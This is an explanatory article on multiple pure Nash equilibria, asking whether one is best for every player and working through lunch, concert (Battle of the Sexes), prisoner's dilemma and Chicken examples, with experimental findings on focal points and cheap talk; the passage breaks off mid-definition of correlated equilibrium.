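# Does a game with several pure Nash equilibria always have one that is best for every player?

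## What the question asks, and the short answer

Game theory studies situations in which what each person gets depends on others' choices as well as their own. A game describes such a situation by listing the players, the strategies open to each of them, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950, is a combination from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Many games have several such equilibria, and the question is whether one of them is always best for every player.

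A game with several pure Nash equilibria need not have one that is best for every player. If two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different concerts, going together to either concert is an equilibrium, and the friends disagree about which is better. A weaker guarantee holds for games with finitely many strategies. If such a game has any pure equilibria, then in at least one of them, no player could do better by switching to another pure equilibrium without making another player worse off.

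### Equilibria in a payoff table

Suppose Ann and Ben want to have lunch together but cannot reach each other, and each must pick a day. A missed meeting is worth nothing to either of them. Each cell of the table lists Ann's payoff first and Ben's second, and a payoff measures how much that person wants the outcome.

| | Ben: Monday | Ben: Tuesday | Ben: Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Monday** | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
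| **Ann: Tuesday** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Wednesday** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A pure strategy is one definite choice, here a day. If both choose Monday, Ann would drop from 4 to 0 by switching alone, and Ben from 3 to 0, so the pair is an equilibrium. The same is true if both choose Tuesday or both choose Wednesday. Ann on Monday with Ben on Tuesday is not an equilibrium, because Ann would gain by joining Ben. The game therefore has three pure equilibria, all of them strict, meaning that anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off.

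A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random, such as going on Monday with probability one half and on Tuesday otherwise. Its payoff is the average of the payoffs from the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, but some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always rather have shown the other face. The question here compares only the pure equilibria of games that have several. Van Damme (2002) reports in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of the field, that almost every game with k pure equilibria also has at least k − 1 mixed ones.

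Having several equilibria is awkward for the concept of Nash equilibrium. Nash's argument for it, which van Damme quotes, started from the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique". If players know a theory that prescribes a strategy for each of them, those strategies must form an equilibrium, or some player would have a reason to deviate. But this argument gives no way to choose between the Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday equilibria. An equilibrium that every player likes at least as well as the others would be an obvious candidate, so it matters whether one exists.

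### Best and undominated equilibria

Write uᵢ(s) for player i's payoff from the combination of strategies s. The two central definitions are these:

- A pure equilibrium s is a **best equilibrium** if uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(t) for every player i and every pure equilibrium t.
- A pure equilibrium s is an **undominated equilibrium** if no pure equilibrium t has uᵢ(t) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every player i and uᵢ(t) > uᵢ(s) for at least one.

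In the lunch game, Monday is best for both players, because Ann gets 4, which no other day exceeds, and Ben gets 3, which is more than he gets on any other day. Now suppose Ben's favourite restaurant opens only on Wednesdays, so that his payoff from a Wednesday lunch rises from 1 to 5. The payoffs to Ann and Ben in the three equilibria are now (4, 3) on Monday, (4, 2) on Tuesday and (1, 5) on Wednesday. Monday still dominates Tuesday, but Ann prefers Monday to Wednesday and Ben prefers Wednesday to Monday, so both of those days are undominated and neither is best for both players.

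The underlying distinction belongs to the mathematics of order. LaValle (2020), in *Dealing with multiple Nash equilibria*, points out that "better for someone and worse for no one" orders equilibria only partially, since some pairs of payoffs are incomparable. In a partial order, a greatest element stands at or above every other element, while a maximal element merely has nothing above it. For people ranked by height there is no difference: whoever has nobody taller above them is at least as tall as everyone. With payoffs to several players there can be many maximal elements and no greatest one. A best equilibrium is a greatest element and an undominated equilibrium a maximal one. (Equilibria that pay everyone the same count as level, so a game may have more than one best equilibrium.)

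Every best equilibrium is undominated, because an equilibrium that dominated it would give some player a higher payoff. The converse holds in a finite game only if all the undominated equilibria give the same payoffs. In that case they are all best, because repeatedly moving from any equilibrium to one that dominates it leads, after finitely many steps, to an undominated one that is at least as good for every player. LaValle, who calls undominated equilibria "admissible", treats having only one as something to hope for and warns that many games have several.

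### Why a finite game has an undominated equilibrium

Every finite game with at least one pure equilibrium has one that no other pure equilibrium dominates. The game has finitely many pure equilibria, so at least one of them, s, has the largest total payoff, summed over all players. If another pure equilibrium t dominated s, it would give every player at least as much and some player more. Its total would then be larger than that of s, which is a contradiction.

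This argument doesn't show that s is a best equilibrium, because one player's gain can outweigh another's loss in the total. With the restaurant open on Wednesdays, the totals are 7 for Monday, 6 for Tuesday and 6 for Wednesday. Monday has the largest total, so it is s, although Ben would get 2 more on Wednesday.

The choice of Monday also depends on the units. Doubling all of Ben's payoffs doesn't change what he would choose in any circumstances, but the totals become 10, 8 and 11, so the proof now picks Wednesday. Both picks are undominated, as the proof shows they must be. An equilibrium that was best for every player would have the largest total under any such rescaling, because it would give each player their highest equilibrium payoff. So the sum of payoffs can be used to prove that an undominated equilibrium exists, but it is a poor guide to which equilibrium the players should expect.

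### A test for a best equilibrium

To check whether a game has a best equilibrium, we can list, for each player, the pure equilibria that give that player the highest payoff. By definition, the best equilibria are the ones on every list, so if no equilibrium is on every list, the game has no best equilibrium.

In the original lunch game, Ann's list is Monday and Tuesday and Ben's is Monday, so they share Monday. Once the restaurant opens, Ben's list becomes Wednesday alone, and they no longer share a day. With three or more players, every two players can share a favourite equilibrium even though no equilibrium is on everyone's list. This happens, for example, in a three-player game with equilibria X, Y and Z if the players' lists are X and Y, Y and Z, and X and Z.

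*Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, 2011) gives a larger example, in which five friends each choose between a film and an opera, and their payoffs depend partly on where the others go. The game has four pure equilibria. In two of them every friend gets 2, the maximum available, so both are best for everyone. In the other two every friend gets 1. The two best equilibria differ only in where George goes, which affects nobody's payoff, including George's.

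Finding the equilibria is the laborious part of the test. A complete payoff table can be checked cell by cell, but it doubles in size with each extra player who has two strategies, so thirty such players need more than a billion cells. Games with many players are therefore often written in a shorter form that lists how each player's payoff depends on the choices of a few neighbours. Gottlob and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game in this form has any pure equilibrium is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. This holds even if each player has at most three neighbours.

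### Infinite games

An infinite game may not even have an undominated equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a positive whole number. If both name n, each receives n; if their numbers differ, both receive nothing. Every matching pair is a strict equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets nothing. But both players prefer matching on n + 1 to matching on n, so the game has infinitely many pure equilibria and each is dominated by another. The proof for finite games fails here because it picks an equilibrium with the largest total payoff, and the totals 2, 4, 6 and so on have no maximum.

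Capping the payoffs does not fix this. If a match on n pays each player 1 − 1/n, every payoff is below 1, but a match on n + 1 is still better for both players than a match on n, so the sequence of improving equilibria has no last, best one.

If the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, some pure equilibrium has the highest total payoff of all the pure equilibria. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its own endpoints, like the numbers from 0 to 1, inclusive. Payoffs are continuous if small enough changes in strategies produce only small changes in payoffs. A limit of pure equilibria is then itself a pure equilibrium, because a player who could gain by deviating at the limit could also gain by deviating at equilibria close enough to it, which is impossible. The set of pure equilibria is therefore compact, so the total payoff reaches a maximum on it,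 and the rest of the proof for finite games applies unchanged.

This still assumes that a pure equilibrium exists. According to van Damme, compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs guarantee an equilibrium, though possibly only a mixed one. A standard theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium if, in addition, any strategy between two available strategies is also available, and a player's payoff never falls and then rises as that player's own strategy moves in a straight line. If mixed equilibria count, these additions are unnecessary. Zhukovskiy and Kudryavtsev (2016) proved in *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium* that with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, there is always a mixed equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates.

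A compact set of equilibria is sufficient for this kind of result but not necessary. Codognato and Ghosal (2002), in *On existence of undominated pure strategy Nash equilibria in anonymous nonatomic games*, showed that undominated pure equilibria exist in games with a continuum of players, each too small to affect the rest, even though the set of pure equilibria may not be compact in the relevant sense.

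A more radical step widens the notion of a mixed strategy. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, allow probabilities that add up correctly over finitely many alternatives but not necessarily over infinitely many, so a player could choose a whole number at random while giving each number probability zero. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium, and that its equilibria form a compact set. Their theorem covers the capped version of the number-naming game but not the original, whose payoffs have no bound. This wider notion doesn't add a pure equilibrium to either version.

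### Best among the equilibria is not the same as efficient

An outcome is efficient if no change would help one player without hurting another. The comparison takes in every cell of the payoff table, including those that are not equilibria, and this makes it a different standard from being the best equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma separates them. Two suspects in separate cells can each confess or stay silent. With the sentences LaValle uses, in years, the first suspect's given first, the game is:

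| | Second confesses | Second stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **First confesses** | 8, 8 | 0, 30 |
| **First stays silent** | 30, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each suspect prefers to serve fewer years. Confessing saves a suspect 22 years if the other confesses and 2 years if the other stays silent, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess. It is the best equilibrium simply because there are no others. Yet each suspect would serve six years less if both stayed silent. *A comparison of the notions of optimality in soft constraints* (2008) notes that this equilibrium is the only one of the game's four outcomes that is not efficient.

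The phrase "Pareto-optimal equilibrium", common in the literature, is easy to misread. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2011), in *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games*, define it as an equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates, and note that an outcome that is not an equilibrium may still dominate it.

Authors also disagree about when one equilibrium beats another. Oliehoek and colleagues use the weak comparison, as in the definition of "undominated" above, which requires that nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. Gottlob and colleagues use the strict one, which requires that every player is better off. In the original lunch game, the payoffs are (4, 3) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday. Monday beats Tuesday on the weak comparison but not on the strict one, because Ann is indifferent. Tuesday is therefore a "Pareto" equilibrium by Gottlob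 and colleagues' definition but a dominated one by Oliehoek and colleagues' definition. In *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), "Pareto-dominates" means only that every player gets at least as much, so two equilibria with identical payoffs dominate each other, and a best equilibrium is one that dominates all the others.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Two criteria for choosing among equilibria go back to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who built a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player strictly more. In the original lunch game, Monday payoff-dominates Wednesday because Ann gets 4 instead of 1 and Ben gets 3 instead of 1. Monday does not payoff-dominate Tuesday, so even a best equilibrium may not payoff-dominate all the others.

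Risk dominance concerns how safe an equilibrium is for players who are unsure which one the others expect. In a game with two players, two strategies each and two strict equilibria, one equilibrium risk-dominates the other if the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger there.

In the lunch game with the restaurant open on Wednesdays and Tuesday removed, Ann would lose 4 by deviating alone from Monday and Ben would lose 3, so the product of their losses is 12. Deviating alone from Wednesday, Ann would lose 1 and Ben 5, for a product of 5. Monday has the larger product, so it risk-dominates Wednesday, even though neither day payoff-dominates the other and the game has no equilibrium that is best for both players. Doubling Ben's payoffs would double both products, so this comparison doesn't depend on the units of each player's payoffs, whereas a comparison of summed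 payoffs does.

Van Damme gives an equivalent test in terms of beliefs. Ann does at least as well by choosing Monday if the probability that Ben will choose it is at least 1/5, since 4 × 1/5 equals 1 × 4/5. Ben's threshold is a probability of 5/8 that Ann will choose Monday. Monday risk-dominates exactly when these thresholds add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.825. For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten replaced the product with a procedure that adjusts the players' expectations step by step. The resulting relation is not always transitive, so A may risk-dominate B and B may risk-dominate C without A risk-dominating C. Payoff dominance and risk dominance can also favour different equilibria of the same game. In some versions of the stag hunt, the equilibrium that gives both hunters a higher payoff is also the riskier one to aim for.

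## Choosing a concert: each player has a different favourite equilibrium

The simplest game with several pure equilibria but none that is best for both players is Battle of the Sexes, which has two players with two strategies each. *Some reflections on the “battle of the sexes”* (Guarnieri and Luzzati, 2018) traces it to *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In the original story a man prefers a prize fight and a woman prefers a ballet, but both care more about spending the evening together. Some later textbooks replace the two outings with a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert.

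Suppose Ann prefers a Bach concert and Ben prefers a Stravinsky concert. They cannot reach each other, and each must go to one of the two. Each player gets 2 if they meet at that player's favourite concert, 1 if they meet at the other, and 0 if they miss each other.

| | Ben: Bach | Ben: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both go to Bach, Ann would drop from 2 to 0 by switching alone, and Ben from 1 to 0. If both go to Stravinsky, Ann would drop from 1 to 0 and Ben from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore strict equilibria. If they go to different concerts, either player would gain by joining the other, so there are no other pure equilibria.

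Ann's favourite equilibrium is Bach and Ben's is Stravinsky, so no equilibrium is best for both. Both equilibria are undominated. They are also efficient because, compared with either one, no cell of the table gives one player more without giving the other less. Ann and Ben would have a good evening at either equilibrium and only have difficulty coordinating on the same one, whereas players in the prisoner's dilemma know what to expect but would both prefer another outcome.

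The game keeps its two equilibria under some changes to the payoffs but not others. Luce and Raiffa set the payoff for missing each other at −1, which leaves both equilibria in place. Guarnieri and Luzzati object that someone who goes alone to their favourite event should still get some enjoyment from it. In one of their examples, company is worth 5, the favourite event 4 and the other event nothing. Meeting then gives one player 9 and the other 5, while two people who each go alone to their favourite get 4 apiece. Both equilibria remain because joining the other person at their favourite event gives 5, more than the 4 from going alone to one's own. If company is worth only 3, each player prefers their own event whatever the other does, and going separately is the only equilibrium.

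Adding a compromise doesn't produce a best equilibrium either. Guarnieri and Luzzati give the couple the option of going to a film. Each player values the film at 2 and company at 5, so both get 7 if they go together. The game now has three pure equilibria, with payoffs (9, 5), (7, 7) and (5, 9). The film is the fairest of the three, but the first player still prefers the equilibrium that pays (9, 5) and the second prefers the one that pays (5, 9).

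### Choosing at random

The concert game also has a mixed equilibrium. Let q be the probability that Ben goes to Bach. Ann's expected payoff is 2q from going to Bach and 1 − q from going to Stravinsky. She is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, since otherwise she would do better by always choosing the concert with the higher expected payoff. They are equal when q = 1/3. The same calculation for Ben shows that Ann must go to Bach with probability 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each player therefore goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3.

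In the mixed equilibrium, Ann and Ben meet at Bach with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and at Stravinsky with the same probability, so they meet 4/9 of the time. With probability 4/9 each sits alone at their own favourite concert, and with probability 1/9 each sits alone at the other's favourite. Ann's expected payoff is 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3, and so is Ben's. Either pure equilibrium would give each of them at least 1, so both prefer either one to the mixed equilibrium, even though they disagree about which concert is better.

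Suppose meeting is worth L at one's favourite concert and S at the other, with L larger than S, and missing each other is worth nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their favourite with probability L/(L + S) and expects a payoff of S × L/(L + S), which is always less than S. Brown University's course notes *Battle of the Sexes* (2025) use values of 7 and 3, which give each player an expected payoff of 2.1. Players can meet less often when missing each other is less painful. In Guarnieri and Luzzati's version with company worth 5, being alone at one's favourite is worth 4, and each player goes to their favourite nine times out of ten in the mixed equilibrium. They meet 18% of the time and expect 4.5, less than the 5 that either would get by giving way.

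The mixed equilibrium is also odd as advice. When Ben mixes as the equilibrium requires, Ann's expected payoff is 2/3 at either concert, so she has no reason to choose Bach two times in three rather than always or never. In his lecture notes *Behavioral Game Theory* (2008), the economist Vincent Crawford suggests reading a mixed equilibrium as a statement about beliefs. On this reading, Ann may have a definite plan, and the probability of 2/3 describes Ben's uncertainty about it. Nobody then has to choose at random, but the payoffs are still poor.

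### A public coin toss

The players can do better if they both see the same coin toss. Suppose each expects the other to go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. After heads, Ann expects Ben to go to Bach, so she does best to go there too, and the same is true for Ben. The same reasoning takes them both to Stravinsky after tails. They always meet, and before the toss each has an expected payoff of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 3/2, more than twice what the mixed equilibrium gives them. Guarnieri and Luzzati note that Luce and Raiffa called this solution "equitable".

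The coin works because it ties the two choices together. In a mixed equilibrium the players randomise independently, and if each goes to their own favourite with the same probability x, they meet with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most one half. With a shared coin, they always meet. The plan is a correlated equilibrium, a rule that gives the players recommendations each finds it best to follow. The recommendation here is public, but in some games, such as Chicken, private recommendations can do better than public ones. Friends who face the same choice every week can take turns instead and average 3/2 each.

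A coin toss does not give the game an equilibrium that is best for both players. Ann would still prefer Bach for certain, which is worth 2 to her, and Ben would still prefer Stravinsky for certain. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time would work just as well as a fair one and would give Ann 1.6 and Ben 1.4, so the players could disagree about which odds to use.

They must also expect each other to follow the coin toss. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes an experiment on other coordination games in which subjects received a public, non-binding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When the suggestion was one of three equally good, symmetric equilibria, 98% coordinated, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When the suggestion was an "unfair" equilibrium, only 16% did. A coin toss is fair beforehand but always selects an unequal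 outcome, so these results leave some doubt about whether the loser would follow it.

### What the selection criteria recommend

Payoff dominance cannot choose between the two concerts, because Bach gives Ann more and Ben less. Each concert does payoff-dominate the mixed equilibrium.

Risk dominance also fails to select a concert, because the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 2 at both. The thresholds for going to Bach, 1/3 for Ann and 2/3 for Ben, show the same tie because they add up to 1.

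Harsanyi and Selten also required a symmetric game to have a symmetric solution. The concert game is symmetric, though the names of the concerts obscure this. Crawford's survey recommends labelling each choice from the player's own point of view, and in the concert game the labels could be "mine" and "yours". Ann and Ben then face identical problems. Each gets 2 for choosing "mine" when the other chooses "yours", 1 for the reverse, and nothing if both choose the same label. A theory based only on the payoffs must therefore give them the same strategy. If both choose "mine", or both choose "yours", they go to different concerts. The only equilibrium in which they use the same strategy is the mixed one.

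So a theory designed to select the most reasonable equilibrium selects the one that both players like least. Defenders of the requirement can reply that this reflects a real obstacle, since nothing in the payoffs distinguishes Ann from Ben. But the conclusion depends on the players choosing independently. If they can both see a fair coin toss, letting it decide the concert also treats them alike, and it gives each an expected payoff of 3/2 instead of 2/3. The symmetry argument is better taken as a reason to look for something outside the payoff table than as a reason to randomize independently and risk ending up at different concerts.

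Even a small asymmetry in the payoffs can make one equilibrium risk-dominant. Suppose Ann's payoff from meeting at Bach rises from 2 to 3, so that the two equilibria give payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The product of losses is now 3 at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky, so Bach risk-dominates. Ann's threshold has fallen to 1/4 while Ben's is still 2/3, and they add up to 11/12. Ann still prefers Bach and Ben still prefers Stravinsky, so neither equilibrium is best for both players. Risk dominance favours Bach only because Ann's payoff at her favourite equilibrium is now three times her payoff at the other, while Ben's is only twice.

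Less intuitively, Ann's stronger preference for Bach makes the players meet there less often in the mixed equilibrium. With payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 2), Ann still goes to Bach with probability 2/3, because that keeps Ben indifferent, but Ben now goes with probability 1/4 instead of 1/3.

### Giving one player an outside option

Another view is that the equilibrium selected should depend on how the players came to be in the game. Suppose Ann first decides whether to go out. If she stays home, both players get 3/2. If she goes out, Ben learns this, and they then choose concerts without further contact. The table lists Ann's three possible plans.

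| | Ben: Bach | Ben: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stay at home** | 3/2, 3/2 | 3/2, 3/2 |
| **Ann: go out, to Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: go out, to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going out to hear Stravinsky gives Ann at most 1, which is less than the 3/2 she gets from staying at home, so she has no reason to do it. If Ben learns that Ann has gone out, he can infer that she is heading for Bach, and his best reply is to go there too. Ann can foresee this, so she goes out and gets 2. This kind of reasoning is called forward induction. Van Damme describes it as interpreting a rational player's past actions, whenever possible, as part of a plan that is optimal overall.

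Harsanyi and Selten's theory leads to the opposite advice. It treats the choice of concerts as the same game whether or not a decision to go out came before it, so the solution is still the mixed equilibrium. Going out is then worth 2/3 to Ann, so she stays at home.

The enlarged game has two pure equilibria. In one, both go to Bach. In the other, Ann stays at home because Ben would go to Stravinsky if Ann went out. Ann prefers the first and Ben the second, by 3/2 to 1, so adding the option to stay at home hasn't created an equilibrium that is best for both. The case for forward induction depends on how Ben would explain Ann's going out. Ben may still go to Stravinsky if he thinks it was a mistake, but if it was deliberate, it makes sense only if Ann is going to Bach. The second explanation assumes that Ann is more rational, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't require Ben to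 accept it.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) tested the idea in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, using a game in which meeting gave one player 600 points and the other 200. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) report the results in their review of the field, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*. In the plain game, pairs reached the first player's favourite equilibrium 19% of the time, almost exactly the 3/16 (18.75%) that the mixed equilibrium implies. When the first player could instead take an outside option that gave each player 300 points, pairs coordinated much more often, as forward induction predicts.

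Two other treatments make that result harder to interpret. In one, the outside option was worth only 100 points. Both equilibria give the first player more than that, so the second player can't tell from a refusal which one the first player is aiming for. Pairs still reached the first player's favourite 63% of the time. In the other, there was no outside option, and the first player moved first without the second player learning the choice. Pairs reached the first player's favourite 62% of the time. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the evidence gives forward induction only limited support, and that much of the effect came from making one player stand out. Ben may go to Bach because Ann has a special role, not because he has worked out what she gave up.

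### Focal points

A focal point is an equilibrium that players converge on because something about it stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that people who need to coordinate look for a clue that each can expect the other to notice, and that this clue can be quite arbitrary. Isoni and colleagues give the example of players called King and Duke, who may both settle on the equilibrium that favours King. Most game theory ignores such names because they don't affect the payoffs.

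Schelling tested the idea informally on acquaintances. When he asked them to name "heads" or "tails" and try to match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. A random pair from such a group would match about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone guessed. Schelling then turned the game into a Battle of the Sexes by making the payoffs unequal, so that matching on heads gave one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails gave the reverse. Of the players who would gain more from heads, 16 out of 22 chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who would gain more from tails. Schelling had argued that the disadvantaged players should follow the convention of choosing heads, since going against it would leave them with nothing. A random pair would match 58% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium.

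Later experiments with real payments were less encouraging. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs of players to choose between two options labelled X and Y. If both chose one option, one player got $5 and the other got either slightly more or much more. If both chose the other option, the payoffs were reversed. Some players had a version in which any match paid both players $5. The table shows the results that Isoni and colleagues report, alongside the matching rate in the mixed equilibrium.

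| Payoffs for matching | Share choosing X | Expected matching rate | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% | 50% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% | 44% |

When the payoffs were equal, X was a useful focal point. When they differed by ten cents, it stopped working, and players matched less often than if each had tossed a coin. Following the label would have cost a player at most ten cents, while failing to match could cost $5, so greed does not easily explain the failure.

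Players seem to have thought about each other, but not in the way that equilibrium theory assumes. With a difference of ten cents, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than their partners did. With larger differences, most players of both types chose their own favourite. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest that "level-k" reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead, explains this pattern. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a guess about how an unsophisticated person would act, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

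An example shows how this could produce the switch. Suppose a level-1 player guesses that the partner will choose the partner's own favourite 53% of the time. If the favourites pay $5.10, insisting on one's own favourite is worth 0.47 × $5.10, or about $2.40, while giving way is worth 0.53 × $5, or $2.65, so giving way is better. If the favourites pay $6, insisting is better, because it is worth $2.82 and giving way is still worth $2.65. Two such players will both give way in the first game and both insist in the second, so they will fail to choose the same concert in either game.

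Higher stakes do not seem to help players coordinate when they prefer different equilibria. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, found that when payoffs were unequal, coordination didn't vary with the stakes and stayed close to the level of the mixed equilibrium. When payoffs were equal, raising the stakes made players more likely to coordinate on the labelled option.

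The letters X and Y used in these experiments are weak clues. Schelling's theory allows for much stronger ones, such as a shared habit or a history of taking turns. But a clue that refers to the players themselves can bring in other motives. Isoni and colleagues describe experiments by the economist Håkan Holm in which Swedish students played the game knowing only whether their partner was male or female. Both men and women insisted on their own favourite more often against women. This improved coordination when a man faced a woman, but two women who each insisted would fail to meet. The students' choices may have reflected their attitudes to gender more than any search for a clue.

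Players can use the payoffs themselves as a clue, and an equal split is a common one. Some players choose it even over a best equilibrium. Isoni and colleagues report a study in which players could match on payoffs of (7, 6) or (6, 6). The first is the best equilibrium, since one player gets more from it and the other gets the same. Only 60% of players in each role chose it, and the other 40% chose the equal split. In the concert game neither equilibrium is equal, so looking for equality doesn't help players unless the game has an added option like Guarnieri and Luzzati's film.

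### Sending messages

The obvious remedy is to let the players talk. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not affect payoffs and binds nobody, so a player can announce one concert and attend the other. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested such messages in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*. Some pairs played without messages. In others, one player could announce an intended action before both chose. In the rest, both players made announcements at the same time, either once or for three rounds, before choosing. Subjects played repeatedly with randomly chosen partners, so they could not build up an understanding with any one person.

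One-way messages worked best by far. According to Crawford's survey, pairs coordinated 95% of the time when only one player could send a message, almost always on the sender's favourite equilibrium. When both players sent a message, pairs coordinated 55% of the time, and three rounds of messages raised this only to 63%. Without messages, the rate was 41% according to Crawford and 48% according to Agranov's more recent survey, *Communication in Games*. By either figure, letting both players send one message helped only modestly.

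The players need a way to tell their roles apart. If only Ann can speak, she announces Bach. If Ben believes her, his best reply is to go to Bach. Ann then has no reason to go elsewhere, since meeting at Bach is her best outcome. But if both can speak, Ann announces Bach and Ben announces Stravinsky, and they are as badly off as before.

The economist Joseph Farrell made this precise in a 1987 model, which Crawford's survey describes. Both players announce a concert simultaneously. If the announcements match, the players go to that concert. If they don't match, the players announce again if another round remains; otherwise they ignore the announcements and play the mixed equilibrium. Farrell assumed that the players behave symmetrically throughout, because they cannot distinguish their roles.

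In the concert game with one round of announcements, each player expects 2/3 if their announcements differ. Let r be the probability that Ben announces Stravinsky. Ann expects 2(1 − r) + (2/3)r from announcing Bach and r + (2/3)(1 − r) from announcing Stravinsky. These are equal when r = 4/5, so, by symmetry, each player announces their own favourite 80% of the time. Their announcements match with probability 2 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 32%. In the other 68% of cases they still have a 4/9 chance of meeting by luck, so they meet about 62% of the time overall. Each player expects 14/15, up from 2/3 without announcements.

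More rounds of announcements help little. A player who knows there will be a second chance has less reason to give way in the first round, and with two rounds each player begins by announcing their own favourite 16 times out of 17. However many rounds there are, each player's expected payoff stays below 1, the payoff from meeting at the other's favourite concert, and the chance of meeting stays below 2/3. These figures depend on the game's payoffs, but Crawford judged the experimental results to be very close to Farrell's predictions.

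One-way communication favours the speaker, but choosing the speaker at random gives both players the same chance of that advantage. As Charness points out, the outcome then depends on which player is chosen, so the random choice serves the same purpose as the public coin toss. If the speaker always gets their favourite concert, each player expects 3/2 before learning who will speak. Crawford finds in his survey that two-way communication works better when both players prefer the same equilibrium and only need reassurance, as in the stag hunt.

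Luce and Raiffa warned, as Guarnieri and Luzzati recount, that announcing a plan might also change the payoffs. If Ann arrogantly declares "I am going to Bach", Ben may resent it enough to prefer an evening alone, and the table would no longer show his payoffs correctly.

Players can also use messages to report how strongly they prefer one equilibrium when the other player doesn't know. In an experiment that Agranov describes, each player privately knew how much the two equilibria were worth to them. Players tended to exaggerate, but free conversation still raised coordination to 85% and nearly doubled their payoffs. When their messages conflicted, they most often went along with the player who reported the stronger preference. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) studied a similar game in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* and found that players told the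 truth about 80% of the time. Payoffs were still higher when only one player could speak, even though both had useful information to share.

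## Chicken: two equilibria in which one player gives way

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash. The payoffs below are from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987).

| | Ben: swerve | Ben: straight |
|---|---|---|
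| **Ann: swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann: straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Ann goes straight and Ben swerves. Ann's payoff would drop from 7 to 6 if she swerved too, and Ben's would drop from 2 to 0 if he went straight. The same holds with the names exchanged, so the game has two strict equilibria. There are no other pure equilibria. If both swerve, either driver would gain 1 by going straight, and if both go straight, either would gain 2 by swerving.

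Ann gets 7 in one equilibrium and 2 in the other, and Ben gets the reverse, so neither equilibrium is best for both. As with the two concerts, neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects one of them. Each driver wants the other to swerve but has more reason to go straight if the other swerves. A theorem in the section on adopting a common technology covers this conflict.

So far this resembles the concert game, but Chicken also has a fair outcome that is quite good for both players. If both swerve, each gets 6, for a total of 12 instead of the 9 in either equilibrium. However, this outcome is not an equilibrium, because a driver who trusts the other to swerve does better by going straight. Friends who have agreed on a concert have no such reason to break their agreement.

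### The mixed equilibrium

Let q be the probability that Ben swerves. Ann expects 6q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 4q, from swerving and 7q from going straight. These are equal when q = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3, or about 4.67. Both swerve with probability 4/9, exactly one swerves with probability 4/9, and they crash with probability 1/9.

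In the concert game both players prefer either pure equilibrium to the mixed one. Here the driver who would give way prefers the mixed equilibrium, which gives an expected payoff of 14/3 rather than 2. If the drivers let a public toss of a fair coin decide who swerves, each expects (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, slightly less than the 14/3 from the mixed equilibrium. The coin prevents crashes, but it also prevents the drivers from both swerving, and with these payoffs the second effect is larger.

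### Private recommendations

The drivers can do better if each receives a recommendation that the other doesn't see. Suppose a mediator picks one of the four outcomes at random, using probabilities that both drivers know. The mediator then tells each driver only their own move in that outcome, which they are free to ignore. The mediator's rule is a correlated equilibrium if each driver does best by following the recommendation, given that the other does too.

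More generally, write p(a, t) for the probability that the mediator recommends strategy a to player i and the combination t to everyone else. The rule is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every strategy a and every alternative b,

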